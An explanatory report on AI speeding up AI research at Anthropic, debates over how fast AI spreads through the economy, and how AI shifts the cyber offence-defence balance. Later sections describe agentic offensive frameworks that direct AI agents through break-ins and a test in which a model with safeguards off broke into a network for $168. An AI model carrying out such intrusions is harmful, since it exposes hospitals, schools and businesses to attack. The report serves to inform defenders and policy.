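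AI is helping to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its software. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

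Claude can also do some of the research. In one trial, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the stronger model could do, in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

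The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

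Engineers produced eight times as much code, the typical researcher felt four times as productive, and the models improved twice as fast. These figures come from different months and measure different things, but they shrink as one would expect if other parts of the work were slowing progress. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

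The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for this question.

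Still, METR's estimate is higher than some careful observers expected. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the gain from AI at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for AI progress as a whole. Its explanation is that engineering is only part of the labour and that progress also depends on computing power and data. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, either these bottlenecks limit progress less than these observers thought, or AI has improved enough to outweigh them.

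Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because people still direct the research and Anthropic is still adding hardware. AI progress has also sped up before without a loop. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method can speed up progress temporarily, but a self-sustaining loop should keep speeding it up, even in a year when companies add little hardware.

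### What has changed since the model's inputs

When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper in March 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and they assumed that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three. At Anthropic, at least, algorithms seem to have contributed more than that. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These include models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, released in 2023. The newer models therefore used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas three years of 4.5-fold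 growth would have meant about 90 times as much.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are also higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of ability, estimates about sixfold progress a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, based on how quickly later models match an earlier one with less computation. The highest figures depend heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. But all of these estimates exceed the 2.5-fold yearly improvement that the conservative case needs.

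It is less clear that the improvement would continue, as the conservative case assumes, once training runs stopped growing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a large part of past progress to one invention, the Transformer, which replaced older network designs for language in 2017 and 2018. Its advantage over those designs increases with the size of the training run, so some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may have come from growing computation.

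Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI has published this measure for 13 models, using text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. The faster fall therefore doesn't show that AI is becoming useful seven times faster. A bigger training run also lowers the loss, so the loss alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from better algorithms and how much from more computation.

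Hardware may become a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power. For now, they can expand faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it, but within a few years their share may be so large that they can expand only as fast as the supply does. The 2.5-fold annual growth in hardware would then depend on how quickly chip factories and power stations can be built, and AI has so far sped up construction much less than programming.

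## How fast new abilities spread through workplaces and institutions

Even fast research changes little outside the laboratory until people use the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades, even if AI keeps improving quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that neither a weak model nor a sudden breakthrough should decide whether people agree with them. If they are right, the pace of change alone is unlikely to overwhelm institutions within a few years, although a pathogen or a cyberattack could still do great harm even if the economy had hardly changed.

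### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt a standard theory of how innovations spread and divide the process into four stages. In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and one or more factors that limit its speed.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same approach |
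| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each customer | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

A model may be capable of a task without being reliable enough to get it right nearly every time. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that people expect software to behave the same way every time, and that some AI products have gone badly wrong because language models don't. Turning a model into a product therefore takes a lot of work that no benchmark measures.

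Then people have to learn what the product is good for. Narayanan gives the example of reasoning models. About a year after OpenAI first released them, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users used one on a given day. When OpenAI had GPT-5 choose the model automatically, use of reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. At least part of the slow uptake was therefore due to an awkward product, which OpenAI fixed in one release, rather than to slow human learning.

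Safety is a more persistent limit on how fast AI spreads. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Doctors have been cautious about relying on AI for diagnosis. Most American doctors use AI for something, such as transcribing dictated notes, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

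The last stage often requires many organisations to change together, and no single user can speed that up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

Factory electrification went through all four stages. The methods were the dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, and the motor, which turns current back into motion. The products followed, and factory owners could begin to buy electric power after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station in 1882. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine, so they gained little. The large gains came with adaptation, when owners gave each machine its own small motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the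 work. This required new buildings and production lines, and workers had to learn new routines. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, productivity did not visibly rise until nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened.

Steam was slower still. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) describes, found that its gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small to affect the economy as a whole.

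Most offices already have computers, so AI doesn't need new wiring, and a company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this removes one delay, and think it explains why AI feels so sudden. People who bought a computer in the 1990s had often spent years getting used to the idea while prices fell, whereas people now have to decide about each new feature as soon as they hear of it. But Narayanan and Kapoor think instant release has made diffusion only slightly faster, because the slow stages come after release.

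Slow adoption may also slow the technology's development. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each version had to drive on real roads to gather the data for the next. If most jobs resemble driving, AI can't become good at them until people let it try, whereas it can learn jobs in the laboratory if they resemble chess. Programming is somewhere in between. Newman suggests that an AI trained to be a superhuman programmer might pick up general skills, such as planning, that would carry over to other work and reduce the need for practice.

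### People, hours and output

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. In the second quarter of the year, just over 21 per cent of American businesses reported using AI, according to government research summarised by TechInformed. The figures are compatible because the weekly user count includes personal use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. Both figures measure whether people use AI at all, not how much of their work they do with it or how much more they produce.

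Even basic estimates of AI adoption vary a great deal. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) in their jobs, and 78 per cent of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI, according to their executives. Allen attributes the differences mainly to firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but employ only 27 per cent of workers, so the share of firms using AI mostly reflects small businesses.

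However, firm size explains less than a quarter of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's figure by number of employees, which raises it from 18 to 32 per cent, still well below 78. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how the questions are worded and who answers them. Allen suggests that firms may report only substantial use to the Census Bureau, and that executives may feel pressure to say they have adopted AI.

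Firms are adopting AI steadily rather than suddenly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used it from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows that by August about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using it. If the share kept rising by three percentage points every six months, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031, though adoption usually speeds up in the middle before it levels off. Comparisons with earlier years are misleading. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and fewer than 10 per cent of firms said yes. It then asked about every part of the business, which accounts for much of the apparent jump to 18 per cent.

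The second measure is the share of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. According to Allen, 12 per cent of workers were using it every day by November 2025, up from about 9 per cent a year earlier. In the executives' survey, 35 per cent of respondents used AI for up to an hour a week (2.5 per cent of a 40-hour week) and another 29 per cent for one to five hours. But hours are becoming a poorer guide as agents improve, because an engineer can spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all night.

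The third measure, output, matters most for the economy and is the hardest to connect to AI. The 2024 study estimated that generative AI raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. Those figures are exactly a quarter of the shares of working hours, so the estimate evidently rests on an assumption that AI makes an hour's work 25 per cent more productive. It doesn't measure what people produced. Even real savings may benefit society little. In law, for instance, Narayanan and Kapoor expect both sides to use AI to file more, so that neither gains.

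Growth figures can also overstate how far AI has spread. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1 per cent. But Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports growth of only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, so we can infer little from one good quarter. AI contributed to the rise mainly because companies were building data centres, and that spending counts towards output even if nobody has yet used them to do anything useful. The economist James Hamilton adds, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), that much of the money went on imported equipment, which made the net contribution smaller.

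### The diffusion gap

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the diffusion gap as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which AI does half of them. He thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be shorter than ten.

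The gap begins only when AI can do nearly all knowledge work, which Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2034. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the length of the gap. Firms are now deciding whether to use AI that needs supervision, and they might decide much faster about AI that doesn't need it.

Alexander starts from the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it had become invaluable for them. He argues that AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, including its makers' revenue growth, so he settles on ten years for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such comparisons. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs reached 20 per cent within three, but PCs were expensive and people may have used them for many more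 hours. Revenue growth partly answers this objection, because people rarely keep paying for something they hardly use, but companies also pay for experiments they later abandon.

Alexander expects a short gap mainly because AI could carry out its own adoption. A firm that bought computers also needed specialist software, an IT department and security experts, and might not have wanted to hire all those people. AI that can do knowledge work can do their jobs too. A company could sign a contract one day, and the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. The AI could also plan the staff training.

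Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied to this kind of argument in September 2025, when Alexander criticised their essay. They wrote that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay, because earlier technology has already sped those parts up and the rest is slow for legal or other outside reasons.

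Each side is right about part of the delay. Much of it comes from work that a capable enough AI could do quickly, such as moving records to a new system or rewriting procedures. The rest comes from needing permission. AI can draft an application for a licence, but a regulator still has to grant it, and a hospital still has to settle who is liable for the AI's mistakes. Alexander largely accepts this, and attributes almost all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation. But he expects AI to start with jobs that need no government approval and build a record there that wins over regulators elsewhere. He also notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years.

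Competition could also weaken the external limits on adoption. Newman suggests in Second Thoughts that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, customers and regulators to restrain such firms, but many cities eventually changed their rules to accommodate Uber. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

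The most advanced AI would keep getting more powerful even if workplaces and institutions took ten years to adopt new abilities. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take about four years to go from doing most knowledge work to surpassing the greatest human experts in most fields. If so, whoever controls the best AI could be far ahead of offices, courts and hospitals that have not yet adopted AI that can do most knowledge work.

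### What the two camps agreed in November 2025

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a near future in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. The essay came out of a workshop where members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

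Most of their agreement depends on strong AGI, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything people do but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, industries will hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust AI, and people who lose one task can usually move to another. They also agree that the results would not be normal at all if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

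They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. They also thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. They jointly predicted that AI in early 2029 would be unable to discover new science independently. That already looks too cautious for mathematics, where AI was solving extremely hard open problems by late 2026, although people had posed those problems.

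Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how strong AGI would come about. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because AI would need feedback from the real world to learn most jobs. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and that progress will accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research.

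Both camps would like AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders would learn to use it against cyberattacks and other threats. They also agree that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic. Slow adoption offers little protection against that, since a company could make its own AI much more capable before anyone outside the company had used it.

### Sudden economic collapse

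In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah. It is a fictional memo, dated June 2028, about an economy that broke down in little more than two years. Citrini described it as "a scenario, not a prediction", but share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction had helped to cause.

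Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises the economic collapse in Citrini's scenario. Companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents, and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. The dismissed workers, who had high salaries and good credit, spend less, and some stop paying their mortgages. Software companies default on their debts because their customers use AI to write their own programs. Output continues to rise, but the income goes to the owners of computing power and doesn't circulate among consumers, which Citrini calls "Ghost GDP". By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 per cent.

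Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days. He argued that AI may improve itself, but that doesn't make firms adopt it faster. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) notes that the economist Tyler Cowen had made the same point earlier. Flight also argued that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than firms now use. The extra demand would raise its price, and firms would stop replacing workers once computing cost more than they did. Higher prices might only slow this replacement, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year.

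Flight also rejected the idea that rising output could destroy demand. If AI makes goods cheaper to produce, prices fall and people can buy more, while the profits get spent, taxed or reinvested. He thinks Citrini's scenario requires wages to collapse completely and the owners of capital to spend nothing, but a recession requires less than that. Workers who lose their jobs cut back immediately, while owners may take years to spend or invest their gains, and a temporary shortfall in spending could put many people out of work. Flight's argument is stronger over the long run. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week, but people found new things to buy and kept working.

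A less dramatic possibility is what the economic historian Robert Allen calls an Engels' pause. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. A repeat would support Citrini's concern about who receives the income from AI, but it could leave workers worse off for decades without causing a crash.

Nine months after the essay appeared, there was no sign of a collapse. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Among people with a university degree, who hold most of the jobs Citrini expected AI to take, it had fallen from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent. For the overall rate to reach 10.2 per cent by June 2028, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10.6 million, or more than half a million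 a month. Unemployment rose about two thirds as fast in the financial crisis, from 5 per cent at the end of 2007 to 10 per cent in October 2009. It rose much faster in the spring of 2020, but only because the pandemic had shut down much of the economy.

The low unemployment rate is only partly good news. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Unemployment could fall if AI were driving people to give up looking for work. But the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, and the number who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them fell by 120,000. The economist Dean Baker offers a simpler explanation in Xinhua's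 *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Job growth had averaged only 47,000 a month over the previous three months, but that was enough to keep unemployment from rising because net immigration was close to zero.

Two other figures fit the pessimistic story somewhat better. Hourly wages rose by 3.0 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so workers' pay bought less. An Engels' pause would look like this, but so would ordinary inflation. Finance, one of the industries that use AI most, had also lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. By November 2025, 63 per cent of its workers were using generative AI, according to Allen's Federal Reserve note. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't say why those jobs disappeared. Even if AI caused all of the losses, the total over 18 months was about a quarter of what Citrini's scenario would now require every month.

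## Why attackers may not be held back by slow adoption

Slow adoption in offices and hospitals is weak evidence about what criminals will do. Kapoor and Narayanan grant, in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process organisations follow to adopt new technology.

Attackers can skip most of the delays that slow a hospital's adoption of AI. An AI agent that often fails partway through a long job is no use for running a payroll, but criminals can use it, because a failed attempt usually does them little harm and the next one may work. No regulator has to approve their software, and nobody has to settle who is liable for its mistakes. Large criminal gangs have staff and routines, so they also need time to learn, but a single member can start using a new tool right away. The advantage is smaller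 in biology, where an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Slow diffusion is therefore evidence against rapid economic upheaval, but not against rapid misuse, and it can make misuse worse. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software. Attackers can use it as soon as they get access. Before the hospital can use a defensive tool, it has to find the money, choose a supplier, check that the tool won't interfere with patient records and train someone to act on its warnings. If that takes two years, the exposure window (the period in which attackers have a capability and defenders are not yet ready for it) lasts two years.

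Adopting AI faster would not necessarily help defenders. Each AI system that a hospital connects to its records gives attackers another target. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, warns that hasty deployment may create new weaknesses in the systems AI is supposed to protect.

### What favours each side

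The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war, where a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. Many people believe attackers have the advantage in computing, though scholars have argued about it for decades. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that favour defenders and nine that favour attackers, and asked how AI would change each. Some of the arguments are much stronger than others, and Lohn doesn't add them up because the field is too varied for a single answer.

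Defenders' greatest advantage is that they control the systems under attack. They choose the software, decide who can open which files and can keep a machine off the internet. Few organisations do this well, because it takes experts. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, every organisation could protect itself about as well as the best-defended large companies do now. A small organisation might even become a harder target than a large one, since it has fewer systems to attack. That might not stop attackers with equally good AI. It depends on how many undiscovered flaws are left. If defenders found and fixed nearly all of them, even a superhuman attacker would have few to exploit.

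Defenders can also record almost anything that happens on their own networks and analyse it with as much computing power as they can afford, while an intruder has to avoid notice and work with less computing power. Large companies already employ people to watch around the clock, so reliable AI would help smaller organisations most. But a patient intruder can learn a lot too. Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said his team took the time to know a network better than the people who had designed it.

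An intruder usually has to get past several defences, and a mistake at any of them can reveal the attack. Defenders can also add delays, for instance by requiring a person to approve large transfers of data. AI strengthens the defenders' advantage only if it speeds up detection more than it speeds up the intruder.

Attackers, however, need only one success. Lohn imagines a defender whose AI finds a million possible ways in and an attacker whose weaker AI finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker can use it. If the two sides search independently and the defender misses one in every thousand of the weaknesses that attackers find, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand will work. But if the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's does, the attacker has nothing to use. Real attacks also often need several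 flaws in combination.

Attackers can also choose their victims. A criminal who wants a ransom can look for the school or hospital with the worst security, so a high average level of security does little to protect the least secure organisations.

The last advantage comes directly from slow adoption, because defenders need permission to buy a tool, hire a specialist or wipe an infected computer. If approvals take most of the time, faster AI mainly helps attackers, who need fewer of them. Organisations can reduce the delay by making some decisions in advance. For example, Lohn suggests that approval to buy a security product could automatically cover its later versions.

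### Better tools can hurt before they help

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that extra investment by both sides tends to favour attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain that this happens because an attacker can use any flaw the defender hasn't fixed, and a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws.

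A simple example shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good tools. If each side finds ten, the defenders will have found and fixed about one of the attackers' ten, leaving the attackers with nine.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix what they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix nothing |
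|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 50 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 90 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 99 |

As tools improve, the danger to an organisation that fixes the flaws it finds rises at first and then falls almost to zero, while the danger to one that fixes nothing keeps rising.

In practice, companies keep adding code, which brings new flaws, so a defender may never find them all. But an attacker and a defender using the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender if they search first.

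### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. Such companies are common. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent required proof of identity beyond a password, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

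This neglect may have been a reasonable risk. Until recently, skilled people had to do much of the work of an attack, and there were far fewer of them than vulnerable companies, so most small firms weren't worth attacking. Companies also rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers, which gives them less reason to prevent breaches.

AI makes small firms worth attacking. Suppose a criminal expects to make $2,000 from breaking into one. If the break-in takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour, nobody will attempt it, but if an AI agent can do it for $200, the criminal gets back ten times the outlay. That price is realistic. A typical break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 on the AI Security Institute's test network, though the network was unguarded and the model's safeguards were off.

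Murphy and Stone also argue that catching up with today's best-defended companies won't be enough, because attackers will exploit newly discovered flaws sooner than they do now. Murphy and Stone expect companies that have neglected their security to invest more, but probably only after attacks have done substantial damage.

The paper is about companies, but schools and hospitals have similar reasons to fall behind. They have to fund security from the same budgets that pay teachers and nurses, and a hospital can't easily switch off a machine for an update when patients need it. Neither can pass the cost on to customers as easily as a business can.

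### The precedent of automated bug-finding

New means of attack have usually led to new means of defence. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) describes the reassuring view that contests such as locks against lockpicks and viruses against antivirus software reach a new equilibrium "without destroying the world".

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a closer precedent in the tools that already search for software flaws automatically. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, including criminals. Yet they became core tools of defence. The security industry paid for much of their development, and defenders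 could get more out of them because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Since language models build on these tools, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the next improvement calls for extraordinary government intervention.

This is the best historical evidence for the defenders, because the tools were superhuman and freely available. But it only shows where the balance between attack and defense ended up. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were neither smooth nor painless. When self-spreading malware first appeared on the internet, it completely upset the balance for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

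They call that period brief. The National Academies are more pessimistic, concluding from the late 1990s and early 2000s that weaknesses can persist for a long time once technology gets ahead of security. In their account, it took major incidents to bring about safer programming, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance.

When a fuzzer finds a flaw, a skilled person still has to turn it into an attack, whereas an AI agent may be able to carry out the remaining steps too. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by an American security think tank, also points out that most automated security tools have been cheap to run, but the most capable AI needs a lot of computing. A defender may be unable to afford it for every system, while an attacker can pay to examine just one. Falling prices will make any given model more affordable for defenders, but the newest models may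 still cost too much to use on every system. CNAS judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, and listed these differences as reasons why that might change.

Finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of defence. Every fix has to reach the computers that need it, and many businesses are slow to install updates. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had more than a thousand fixes in one month. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record.

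### Why defenders can't simply hand the work to AI

In their consultation, the National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. AI can easily shorten an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw or writing a deceptive message. Defenders' work is harder to shorten because they have to check warnings, coordinate several teams and change systems that other people are using. The National Academies make no formal findings, and they note that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defence. Their forecast is therefore an informed judgement based on how the work is organised.

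Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, reached the same conclusion from the defenders' side. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, published by the NCSC, he quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. Martin (2026) summarises Chismon's reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, because it either gets in or it doesn't. A defender's AI often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where its mistakes can cause the disruption it is meant to prevent.

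Such mistakes can do a lot of damage. Lohn recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each risky action and answer for it, and that organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

This limits what AI can do for defence now, but defenders can still use it for many safer tasks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, proposes using AI to strengthen systems before an attack and to detect threats. A company can also test a fix on a copy of its network before applying it to the real one. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

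The National Academies think AI could give defenders a lasting advantage in the longer term. Organisations now usually check their security only periodically. AI could continuously search for flaws, repair them and look for intruders, using an up-to-date picture of the whole network. The advantage would grow as defenders gained a fuller view of their own systems, which attackers would find hard to copy. It would require sustained investment and cooperation, so it might come much later to organisations that now struggle to install updates.

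### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. For a while, defenders seemed to be ahead. Software makers released fixes at record rates over the summer, and Martin reports that by late September attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws nearly as fast as companies were finding them.

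Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen the rise since September. Security teams had built these frameworks to test their own defences, and attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

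The frameworks exploited only familiar weaknesses and gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already have obtained. But they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run in large numbers. They are a counterexample to the bug-finding precedent. As with bug-finding, the tools began on the defenders' side, but attackers quickly found them useful, and the NCSC does not think defenders can yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

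The NCSC also judged that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This strongly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that society can defend itself without stopping the technology. But society may still fail to do so, since the businesses that lack good practice have already had years to adopt it. AI can now find forgotten passwords and unprotected connections in minutes, when they might once have gone unnoticed for years.

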